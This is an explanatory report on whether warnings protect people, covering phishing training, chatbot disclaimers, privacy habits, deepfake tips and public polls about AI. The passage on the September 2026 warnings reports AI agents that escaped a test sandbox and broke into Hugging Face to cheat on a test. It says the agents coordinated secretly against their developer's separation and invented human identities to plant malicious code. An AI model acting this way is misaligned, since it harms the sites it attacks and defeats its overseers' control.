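Another approach is to teach people to spot the danger themselves. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this at UC San Diego Health, a large American health system. The health system randomly divided more than 19,500 employees into five groups and, over eight months in 2023, sent them ten different fake phishing emails, roughly one a month to each person. In four of the groups, employees who clicked the link in an email saw a lesson on phishing, either a page to read or an exercise with questions. Those in the fifth group saw only an error page.

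The training made little difference. Averaged over the ten emails, untrained employees clicked on about 14% and trained employees on about 12%, a gap of 1.7 percentage points. The content of the email mattered far more. About 31% of people clicked on a message about the vacation policy, whether or not they had been trained, while around 2% clicked on one about an Outlook password. More than half of the staff clicked on at least one link during the trial, so the problem isn't confined to a few gullible people.

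The employees also had to take a general computer security course every year. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently employees had taken it and whether they clicked.

One reason for the small effect is that few people read the lessons. More than half of the visits to a lesson ended within ten seconds, and employees finished only 24% of the lessons. Those who had finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on later emails than those who hadn't. But employees chose whether to finish, and careful ones may have been more likely to. Employees who finished several of the reading pages were more likely to click later. A lesson is unlikely to cause more clicking, so this also suggests that the employees who finished differed from those who didn't.

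Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier trial at another organisation, where employees who received training did no better than those who received only emails warning of consequences if they clicked again. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from the reminder that phishing exists.

The browser warnings had several advantages over the lessons. They appeared just as the person was about to open the site, named the danger on that site and offered an easy way back. Malware and phishing warnings were also almost never wrong. Employees had to remember the lessons weeks later, in the middle of other work. The biggest difference may be that the browser had already detected the threat, while employees had to work out for themselves which emails were dangerous. No experiment varied all these features separately, so it is unclear how much each one contributes.

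### "Can make mistakes"

Chatbot companies usually display a short notice under the box where people type, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The notice doesn't interrupt anyone, and it is the same whether the answer contains a poem or a drug dose. For someone who asks five questions a day, it will appear about 1,800 times a year. Judging by the browser studies, it probably does very little to protect people.

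*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the warning in its title on 186 medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses for each of three patients, then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. Those who saw a prominent warning changed their answer 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who saw none.

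The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The students also gave the advice about half the weight that people gave advice in earlier experiments of this type, so there was little trust for the warning to reduce. Because the researchers deliberately made the cases ambiguous, the results show how much students followed the advice, not whether they caught errors.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods tested. In one of the studies, Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people AI advice on logic puzzles and estimation problems, some of it wrong. A permanent disclaimer and highlighting the words the model was unsure of each made people less likely to follow wrong advice in at least some versions of the test.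 But neither generally made people better at telling good advice from bad, and some participants became more confident after a bad decision.

Researchers disagree about how to read these results. *PaperTrail* (2026), summarizing the same experiment, describes simple, permanent disclaimers as potentially effective. Both readings are defensible, because a disclaimer that makes people distrust everything will lead them to accept fewer errors but also to reject more correct answers. Suppose a chatbot is right 95 times out of 100, and a notice leads people to reject one answer in ten at random. They will reject 19 correct answers for every wrong one, or 99 if the chatbot improves to 99 out of 100. As chatbots improve, an unchanging notice becomes more like the certificate warnings, which people had learned were usually false alarms.

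A general warning can lower people's trust in AI without protecting them from its false claims. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which Spearing and colleagues told people in advance that AI is an unreliable source. People trusted AI less afterwards, but specific false claims written by AI influenced them just as much.

### Marking the doubtful parts

A warning about a particular answer could work better, provided that the chatbot can identify which of its answers are doubtful. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) asked 5,151 people to judge a chatbot's answer on gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw the chatbot's confidence, as a label or a percentage, some saw information about its sources, and others saw neither. These signals slightly affected how accurate people thought the answer was and how much they trusted the chatbot, but the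 effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. People were wary of the medical answers whatever signal they saw.

Interviews with eight chatbot users help explain why the effect was small. Some took 85% confidence to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right, while others thought 85% of the answer was accurate, or 85% of it came from the source it cited. The designers hoped the signal would encourage people to check answers, but one user took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

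More detail can make this worse. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, a third saw uncertain words shaded in red, and a fourth saw no scores.

People who saw the shaded words agreed with the chatbot more often. Those who saw scores for each step made fewer searches and opened fewer links, apparently relying on the scores instead. None of the three displays reliably made people's answers more accurate. The chatbot's answers came from an older, weaker model, and the questions may have been too hard for any display to help, but the displays clearly did not make readers more cautious.

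Sources have a better record than explanations at helping people decide when to rely on a chatbot. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that people relied more on a chatbot when it explained its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. When it gave sources, people relied more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People can check a source, while an explanation may only make an answer feel complete. But a link can also impress people who never open it, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research showing that citations can raise trust even when the sources offer little support.

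Telling people where a system tends to fail also looks promising. In a study that Blanchard and colleagues describe, Cabrera, Perer and Hong gave people short descriptions of the kinds of cases an AI got wrong, and people became better at catching its errors in three tasks. Such descriptions would fit the mental models approach, because most people already know that AI can make mistakes.

### Do people check?

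Like Kelley and colleagues, Warren and colleagues found that most people check AI output at least some of the time. The 1,000 American AI users in their survey mainly looked for information elsewhere or inspected the chatbot's sources, and made little use of any confidence information it gave.

Trust in chatbots is fairly high as well. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. They found that 63% to 70%, depending on the topic, trusted chatbots at least somewhat to be accurate about health, legal matters, elections, climate change and public services. People trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more on most topics. Trust is probably lower nationally, since 93% of the sample had used a chatbot, compared with 58% of the public in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC.

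Checking a chatbot's answers doesn't always work. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that people still relied too much on a chatbot even when they had an ordinary search engine available. They tended to look for confirmation of what they already thought, and when they found conflicting information, they were more likely to agree with the chatbot if its manner was warm. People who knew more about chatbots were better at finding the right answer when the chatbot misled them.

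Even people with strong reasons to check AI output sometimes fail to do so. Lawyers can face penalties for citing court rulings that don't exist, and newspapers have reported on such cases since 2023. Yet by May 2026, a public database listed 1,434 legal cases involving material invented by AI, according to Blanchard and colleagues.

Some failures have little to do with checking a chatbot's answers. Another trial in the review, with 1,298 participants, tested whether chatbots helped people work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. On their own, the chatbots identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using them did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who used whatever they normally would. The failure arose somewhere in the conversation, and a notice that chatbots make mistakes can't help someone who left out a symptom.

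### Hanging up and calling back

The Federal Trade Commission advised people to call the relative back, and the FBI added the advice to agree on a family code word. Neither agency said how many losses its advice prevents or how many families follow it.

The complaints that the FBI collects don't show how many families use code words or whether the words prevent scams. A grandmother who loses $10,000 may report it, but one who asks for the code word and hears the caller hang up has little reason to report the call. If complaints fell, code words might be working, or criminals might have moved on to something more profitable. Researchers could survey families to find out how many have agreed on a word, but they would also need to ask each member separately what it is, because a word that only one person remembers is useless.

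Researchers have not measured whether family code words reduce losses, so the best guide is how well similar warnings have worked. Like the phishing lessons, advice to agree on a code word comes long before the danger, and people have to remember it while frightened. Recent security courses at the health system showed no benefit, which is a bad sign for a code word that a family agreed on only once.

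But calling back doesn't require people to judge whether a message is real, as the phishing lessons did. The grandmother only has to recognise that a relative is asking for money, which is much easier than deciding whether the voice sounds right. She still needs to know what to do if the caller claims to be too upset to remember the code word or begs her not to hang up. If she has agreed in advance to end any call where the word is missing, she doesn't have to judge whether the caller's excuse is true.

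Families also need to limit the rule to calls that ask for money. By the earlier estimate, about one household in 40,000 loses money to a distress scam each year. If a household gets 500 calls a year from relatives, only about one call in 20 million leads to such a loss. Anyone who asked for the word on every call would soon stop, just as the students stopped refusing risky apps. Calls that ask for money are rare enough that people would keep asking.

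### Removing the need for a warning

Browsers also protected people without showing them a warning. When a well-known site loaded something from a dangerous address, such as an infected advertisement, Chrome stopped the whole page and showed a malware warning, while Firefox silently blocked the dangerous part and displayed the rest. The share of malware warnings that Chrome users ignored varied from 11% to 25% week to week, while in Firefox it stayed within one percentage point of the average. Akhawe and Felt suspected that Chrome's users didn't believe a warning about a site they trusted.

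UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month, and its filter blocks half of them before any employee sees them, according to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025). Even if the filter were 99.9% successful, about 15,000 potentially malicious emails could still get through.

If staff clicked on the real phishing emails that the filter misses as often as on the test ones, they would click about 2,060 times a month without training and about 1,800 times with it. A filter that caught half of those emails would prevent about 1,030 clicks a month among untrained staff, about four times as many as the training would. Real phishing emails may be less convincing than the test ones, but that would reduce both benefits by the same proportion.

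Banks can do something similar for transfers. In October 2024, Britain changed its rules so that a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud can hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before. That month it also began requiring banks to refund most customers whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. A delay gives a frightened grandmother time to reach her grandson, and the refund rule gives the bank a reason to delay. Herley had complained that advisers lose nothing when they waste people's time, but under the refund rule a bank loses money when it misses a fraud.

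Delaying payments also burdens honest customers, because fraud is rare. Suppose that one transfer in 100,000 is fraudulent, and that a bank's software flags 90% of the frauds and one in 200 honest payments. The bank would hold up about 550 honest customers for every fraud it stopped. Some of those customers would be buying a house or paying a hospital. A bank can lower this ratio by holding only large payments to people the customer has never paid before. Phone companies that block suspicious calls face the same problem, since a blocked call might be from a hospital. Their blocking would also miss a criminal who calls from an ordinary number that nobody has reported yet.

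AI companies could also make chatbots give fewer wrong answers. HIT Consultant (2025) reports that researchers at Mount Sinai in New York put made-up medical terms into questions for chatbots, which often explained the terms in detail. The chatbots did this far less often when the researchers added one line saying that the question might contain errors, a caution that people would probably have skimmed over.

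Companies have less reason to fix chatbot errors if a disclaimer protects them from liability. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Rulings like this push companies to prevent errors, though a company may also respond by limiting the questions its chatbot answers.

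### When a warning is still worth giving

Calls from unknown numbers reach people unfiltered and chatbots make mistakes, so people will still need some warnings. The warnings that have worked best interrupted people just before they acted, named a specific danger and were nearly always accurate. They also came with a safe option that took no more effort than the risky one, which is especially important because people decide in a second or two and seldom read the explanation.

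Few warnings about AI meet those conditions now, but some could. When a customer sends a large sum to someone new, a bank's app could ask whether a relative has just phoned in trouble, and offer a button that pauses the payment until she has called the relative back. The advice would reach her while she could still use it. Criminals would coach their victims to answer no, as they already coach them to lie to bank staff, so the bank would have to test how many people the question stops.

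A chatbot could likewise replace its permanent notice with a warning that appears only beside drug doses and links to the official leaflet. This would be a false alarm more often than a malware warning, since most doses would be correct, but opening the leaflet would take only a few seconds and a wrong dose could put someone in the hospital. Blanchard and colleagues found no experiment that compared how carefully people scrutinise high-risk and low-risk answers, so a company could test the warning on half of its users to learn whether it makes them check the dose.

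## Why does protective effort go to the wrong place?

A warning that gets people to act can still fail if they do the wrong thing. The man who listened carefully for a robotic tone lost his money anyway. Misdirected effort like his takes time, does little to prevent the harm, and can make people feel safe enough to take risks they would otherwise avoid. People may misdirect their effort because they misunderstand the danger, because they follow a tip that no longer works, or because a warning makes them doubt everything.

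### Hiding the wrong details

People who worry about what a chatbot learns from them often leave out their names. But a language model can also infer personal facts from remarks that never state them. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 Americans to prevent such inferences, using 32 short comments from a collection of computer-generated texts. Each comment gave away one fact about its imaginary writer: age, sex, place of birth, location, education, income, occupation or relationship status.

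After a practice round, each participant worked through four comments. For each one, they first estimated how likely a model was to infer each of the eight facts. The researchers then told them which fact it could infer and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide that fact but keep the meaning. Finally, the researchers tested whether a language model could still infer the fact from the new version.

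Participants recognised the exposed fact 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They were best at noticing clues to location, but noticed only 21% of the clues to occupation. They also often suspected leaks that weren't there.

Their rewrites hid the fact in only 28% of cases, even though the researchers had told them what to hide, which nobody does outside a study. The researchers then sorted 124 of the rewrites by kind of edit, and some used more than one kind. They had picked roughly equal numbers of successes and failures where they could, so the table shows which edits worked better than others, not how often each would normally work.

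| Edit | Rewrites that used it | Rewrites that hid the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 74 | 27 |
| Deleting words | 41 | 26 |
| Using a more general term | 24 | 16 |
| Making the text vaguer | 14 | 10 |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 12 | 7 |

Paraphrasing was the most popular edit and did worst. When an imaginary taxi driver's comment mentioned driving people around, one participant changed this to giving them rides, which points to the same job. Another comment praised an MBA. One person replaced "MBA" with "my degree", which worked, while another deleted "career-wise" and left "MBA" in place. The model was drawing conclusions from the content of the comments, whereas paraphrasing would help against somebody recognising the writer's style.

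ChatGPT, given the same task, succeeded half the time. Rescriber, a program that removes personal information from messages, succeeded 24% of the time when it substituted placeholders and 12% when it substituted general terms. Those figures cover only the 78% of comments in which it detected anything, and its designers built it to catch names and similar details, not indirect clues. Asking ChatGPT to clean up a message sends the original to OpenAI, so this could protect a post on a public forum but not keep a secret from OpenAI.

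The participants were paid a small amount to disguise the identities of invented strangers, and might have tried harder to protect their own secrets. The study still casts doubt on the common habit of removing only names.

### Whom people think they are hiding from

For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. Ten took some care over what they revealed. One asked the chatbot to treat her troubles as those of a 65-year-old woman in a book. The other eleven did not, because they trusted the company, thought precautions were pointless or hoped their data would help others.

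People's precautions depended partly on whom they feared. Those who imagined hackers often left out identifying details. Those who imagined employers or insurers reading their chats were more broadly anxious but seldom did anything about it. Kwesi and colleagues suggest that hacking brings to mind an immediate harm such as identity theft, while people didn't connect a lost job or a higher premium with what they had typed. Some guarded their card numbers but saw little risk in describing their feelings. One man, who talked to a chatbot about his weight, assumed that anybody who got into his data would be disappointed because his life was "nothing special", and the bus driver made the same mistake about hackers.

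Participants also disagreed about who was mainly responsible for protecting their data. Six named users, eleven the companies and four the government. Those who held users responsible tended to withhold more than the others did. The majority may be right that companies or the government should protect them, since the experts in the Delphi study also assigned most responsibility to developers and regulators. But holding that view doesn't protect what they share. Seven participants also believed that HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, covered their chats, but it applies to health care providers and their business associates, and most chatbot companies are neither.

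The link between whom people hold responsible and how they behave is tentative because it rests on only 21 interviews. The behavior may also come first, since a person who has taken no precautions has a reason to say that precautions are the company's job.

### What deleting a chat achieves

Many people share information with chatbots first and try to remove it afterwards. In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 British chatbot users. The most common precaution was deleting the chat history, which 31% had done. Only 7% had opted out of letting the company train its models on their chats.

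The researchers showed participants a mock settings page and asked what opting out would do. Of the participants, 54% correctly said that it would keep future chats out of training but would not remove what the model had already learned. Another 36% thought it would do both, and 10% thought it would do nothing. Almost half expected that deleting their chats or account would make the model forget them within a few days.

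In practice, a company would have to retrain the model from scratch to be sure of removing those traces, which is too expensive to do for each request. Opting out before a sensitive conversation therefore protects people in a way that opting out or deleting afterward can't. The wording of the setting may not make this clear. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), one participant intended to opt out but decided to keep sharing after reading a description of the setting consistent with ChatGPT's own.

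People also disagree about how to delete what they have told a chatbot. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports interviews with 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. They suggested changing the settings, contacting customer support, closing the browser or telling the chatbot to delete the conversation. The last method fails in ChatGPT, according to *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026). Asking ChatGPT to forget a fact, or removing the fact from its saved memories, leaves it in the original chat. Deleting the message that contained the fact may not be enough either, because later replies can repeat it.

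Deleting everything works better, though not perfectly. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested commercial assistants after complete deletion and found that all of them still leaked some personal facts. ChatGPT's leakage rate was 14.5% in one test setup and 26.7% in another, while Microsoft Copilot's was 2.2% in the first. Companies also keep some data themselves. According to *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025), Google kept chats for three years if human reviewers had read them, even if the user deleted them, and Anthropic kept some content flagged for safety for up to seven years.

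Fifteen of the 18 people in the reproductive health interviews suspected that companies keep copies of chats. Fourteen had deleted chats or said they would. Deleting chats can be sensible for hiding them from someone who might pick up the phone. One participant shared an account with a partner, and the chatbot revealed the partner's health information. Deletion protects people much less if they fear a subpoena, as several participants did, and leaving the details out is safer.

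### Tips for spotting fakes expire

Correct advice can also become outdated. *In Ictu Oculi* (Li, Chang and Lyu, 2018) showed that people in fake videos rarely blinked, probably because the software had been trained on few photographs of people with closed eyes. Lyu later recalled that within weeks he was receiving fakes in which people blinked more normally. Advice to count fingers in images likewise became less reliable as image generators got better at drawing hands.

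Phishing addresses changed in a similar way, but there the criminals had to adapt. A tip about hands becomes outdated without any effort by criminals, because the companies that make image generators want to draw good hands for their honest customers. The tip can then do harm, because someone who counts five fingers may conclude that the picture is real when the count is no longer useful evidence.

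Experiments in 2025 found that people were not much better than chance at spotting fakes. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca et al., 2025) analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players of an online quiz. They were right 62% of the time, when guessing would have been right about half the time. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners thought a cloned voice and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Companies have since released better generators, so people would probably do worse now.

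These results suggest that the FBI's advice to listen closely to a caller's tone is weak. A grandmother who detects 60% of cloned voices would still miss 40%, even before accounting for the effect of fear.

Some training does help people detect AI-generated faces. Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, gave people about five minutes of instruction on flaws such as odd hairlines and the wrong number of teeth. Among people with ordinary face-recognition skills, those without training detected about 31% of the fake faces and those with training about 51%. But the fakes all came from StyleGAN3, a generator released in 2021. People looking at a picture online don't know which program made it, so they can't tell whether the flaws they have learned still apply.

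Advisers who want to keep such tips could test them against current generators and print the date of the last test next to each one. The advice to call back on a known number doesn't need a test date, because it doesn't depend on spotting flaws in a fake.

### Suspicion that spreads to the truth

Warning people about fake videos can make them doubt real ones too. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, ran two online experiments on warnings about deepfakes, which are realistic videos of people saying or doing things they never did. The warnings made people more likely to think that the videos they watched were fake, including the real ones, but didn't make them better at spotting manipulated videos.

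To see why that is no improvement, suppose a woman watches 100 videos, 90 real and 10 fake. Before a warning, she believes 80% of the real ones and 60% of the fakes. Afterward, she believes 60% of the real ones and 40% of the fakes.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Real videos she wrongly rejects | 18 | 36 |
| Fakes she wrongly believes | 6 | 4 |
| Total mistakes | 24 | 40 |

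The warning made her no better at telling real videos from fakes, because she believes real ones 20 percentage points more often than fakes both before and after it. A researcher who showed her only the fakes would miss this and call the warning a success. If half of the videos had been fake, she would have made 40 mistakes with or without the warning. A warning that improved her judgement would widen the gap, for example by cutting her belief in fakes to 40% while she still believed 80% of the real videos. With the original mix of videos, she would then make 22 mistakes.

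Some mistakes do more harm than others, so general suspicion is sometimes worthwhile. If the grandmother doubts her real grandson, she has to make one phone call, but believing a false one could cost her $10,000. Wrongly rejecting a real video of a flood or of a politician taking a bribe can do more harm than doubting a real grandson, and the viewer usually has no one to call to check. Widespread doubt also makes it easier for a celebrity to dismiss genuine pictures as fakes.

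Labels on AI-made content can also misdirect caution. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate and people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. Participants assumed the label meant an AI had written the whole headline without human supervision.

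Readers reacted fairly mildly to the AI label, which had about a third of the effect of a "false" label. Fact-checkers attach "false" only to claims they believe are false, so that label widens the gap between belief in true and false headlines. An AI label describes how a text was made, and it helps readers judge truth only if AI-written headlines are false more often than others.

### Blaming AI for the November outages

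Suspicion of AI can also lead people to blame it for the wrong thing. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, a series of technical failures disrupted email, flights and banking in the United States and elsewhere. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, called AI the "chief suspect". Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the explanations that officials and firms gave.

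| Date | What failed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft's email and office programs | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft had begun installing over the summer |
| November 13 | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, which stopped flights for more than four hours | A malfunction in the network |
| November 16 | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
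| November 17 | Apple's music service and app store | An internal update |
| November 17 | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance, according to the agency |

Microsoft said that "AI / agents" had not caused its outage. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Hackers did break into an unclassified CIA system, but that was a separate incident.

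AI did have an indirect role, because it has helped people find many security flaws. Organisations are hurrying to fix these flaws before criminals use them, and hurried fixes can break things. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the NSA's network went down because some systems didn't restart properly after such fixes. Mathis cites a report that experts blamed similar fixes for most of the failures, though the companies did not go that far in their own explanations.

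Some headlines simplified this. *The Public Is Prepping for Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) links to an article whose headline says that banks and the NSA had admitted AI caused the outages. Fortune, which published *Britain and the Pentagon told people to get ready in October* (Lichtenberg, 2026), also ran a headline about bank accounts and airline tickets "under attack from rogue AI". Readers who picture AI as a film villain would find that easy to believe. In *AI Probably Didn't Cause the National Ground Stop*, the blogger Greenwood (2026) thought it unlikely that AI had directly stopped the flights, and blamed technology companies for the public's disbelief.

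It is hard to say how many people blamed AI for the outages. *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) reports that suspected bots produced nearly a third of the conspiratorial posts, so social media overstated the number of believers. In a poll reported in Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles*, 46% thought the glitches were no coincidence. People could give that answer because they suspected hackers, a government plot or AI, or because they had correctly heard about rushed security fixes. *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (YouGov, 2026) also found that 65% were at least somewhat worried about major cyberattacks.

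The fear led people to stock up. CBS News' *Consumers stock their doomsday pantries as tech outages cause jitters* (2026) reported a surge in sales of generators and canned goods, although Lichtenberg notes that the buying began weeks before the outages. The Federal Emergency Management Agency sensibly recommends keeping at least three days of food and water. But a generator is no help when a bank's software fails, whereas some cash or an account at another bank would be. Disaster experts quoted in Skinner's *Doomsday mistakes to avoid as mass outages hit US* (2026) warned against panic buying and against neglecting communication plans and ties with neighbors.

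The worst mistake would be to hear that updates caused the outages and turn off updates at home. The flaws that AI has helped to find stay open until somebody installs the fix, and criminals can use AI to look for them too. Companies can test updates more carefully before installing them on important systems. Someone with one laptop is better off leaving automatic updates on and backing up important files.

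## Do warnings of catastrophe change what people believe?

In September 2026, several people who build AI warned publicly that it might escape human control. When a string of computer systems failed that November, some people immediately blamed AI, perhaps because they had been hearing about this danger all autumn. Such warnings give households nothing to install or check, so at first they can mainly change what people believe. Pollsters asked Americans about AI before and after the September warnings, and researchers have run experiments in which people read or listened to similar ones.

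### The warnings of September 2026

The warnings followed several incidents with AI agents, programs that work through long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) describes three of them. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems escaped from their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, to look for a way to cheat on the test. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated without payment from OpenAI and found that 1,200 agents had discovered a way to message one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that 700 had joined the attack. Agents that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing invented human identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project. Other OpenAI agents took over an old German-language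 wiki and used it to help one another with their tasks.

In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned after three years at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His social media posts warning about AI were seen by 100 million people, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Hubinger has put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026).

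On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down. The Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports his fear that, without more work on safeguards, a swarm of AI agents could be able to seize control of the internet within six to twelve months. He also wanted AI companies to give outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops, which Anthropic and OpenAI promised to do. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported slower "pacing", while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg resisted a coordinated slowdown. President Trump also resisted one because he feared it would give China an advantage.

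Glyn Moody, who wrote the Techdirt article, objected to headlines about agents going "rogue" because he thought the word treated machines as people and hid the important issues. His objection has some merit, since the agents were trying to do well on a test that OpenAI had set. A reader who pictures a film villain may wonder what the agents wanted, and forget to ask why OpenAI's barriers failed or why the company apparently took months to disclose the wiki incident. But a milder word such as "malfunction" would also mislead, because hundreds of agents had cooperated on a break-in that nobody authorised.

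### Polls before and after

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on September 30 that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That figure alone doesn't show that warnings had frightened the country. When the poll repeated an older question about whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, 53% expected more harm, compared with 55% in Quinnipiac's March poll, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

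The March poll reached 1,397 people by telephone and had a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. If the September sample was similar, the two-point fall could easily be due to chance, which would be an unlikely explanation only if the gap were almost five points. The big change came earlier, as only 44% had expected more harm than good in April 2025.

Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos found a small rise over a shorter period. In a poll that ended on September 20, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. That was the highest figure since they first asked in March, but again the rise could be due to chance.

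Other polls are harder to compare. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In October, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC put the figure at 64% (Associated Press, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). A good deal of the gap is probably due to method, because the two organisations recruit their respondents differently, and 8% in the October poll thought AI was moving too slowly, compared with 2% in May. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the warnings calmed people down.

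YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers over three years and shows a large increase in worry only among liberals.

| Opinion | Earlier | September or October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% |
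| AI is developing too fast (YouGov, then AP-NORC) | 71% in May 2026 | 64% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% |

Americans were already uneasy about AI before September. In August, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about it. Worries unrelated to extinction were growing too. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. So even a sharp rise in fear after September could have had a cause other than the warnings.

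### What a worried answer means

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that people could relate to the film *The Terminator*, in which robots kill everybody, but added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. If a pollster asked whether he was concerned about human survival, he might well say yes, and so might someone who had read Amodei's essay and thought of little else since. Both would be among Quinnipiac's 73%. Pollsters have to ask separately how high the issue ranks for them, which researchers call its salience.

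The wording also made it easy to agree. Quinnipiac asked about future systems that "could potentially" threaten human survival, and someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can reasonably be somewhat concerned. In September, 38% were very concerned about this, the same share that had been very concerned about AI in general in March. Some people may have been expressing the same general unease both times.

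When people had to choose between two dangers, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. The September warnings were largely about agents, so many people who heard them seem to have kept their earlier view of which danger is greater. But Quinnipiac didn't report this question in March, and the share worried about agents may have been lower then.

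The answers a poll offers matter as much. Reuters/Ipsos found that 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while about a third chose neither. Ten days later, Quinnipiac offered four opinions about what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down, for a total of 77%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reports that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. A campaigner could accurately cite 55%, 77% or 30%, depending on the point she wanted to make.

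The answers are still informative despite these problems. If people were worried only because they knew nothing about AI, concern should fall with knowledge. But in March, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. People rated their own knowledge, though, and fear may have led some of them to read more about AI.

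### Five headlines

Experiments can isolate the effect of a warning by giving it to some people and not to others. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They tested the common complaint that talk of extinction makes people forget the harm AI does now, such as spreading false information or repeating social prejudice.

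Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were all about catastrophe, another's were about present harms, and the third's were about benefits. A fourth group read nothing. All four groups then rated what AI was capable of causing, and in the later experiments also how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

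The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. The average rating rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is what would happen if 28 in every 100 people moved up one point and nobody else moved. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31, but this was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

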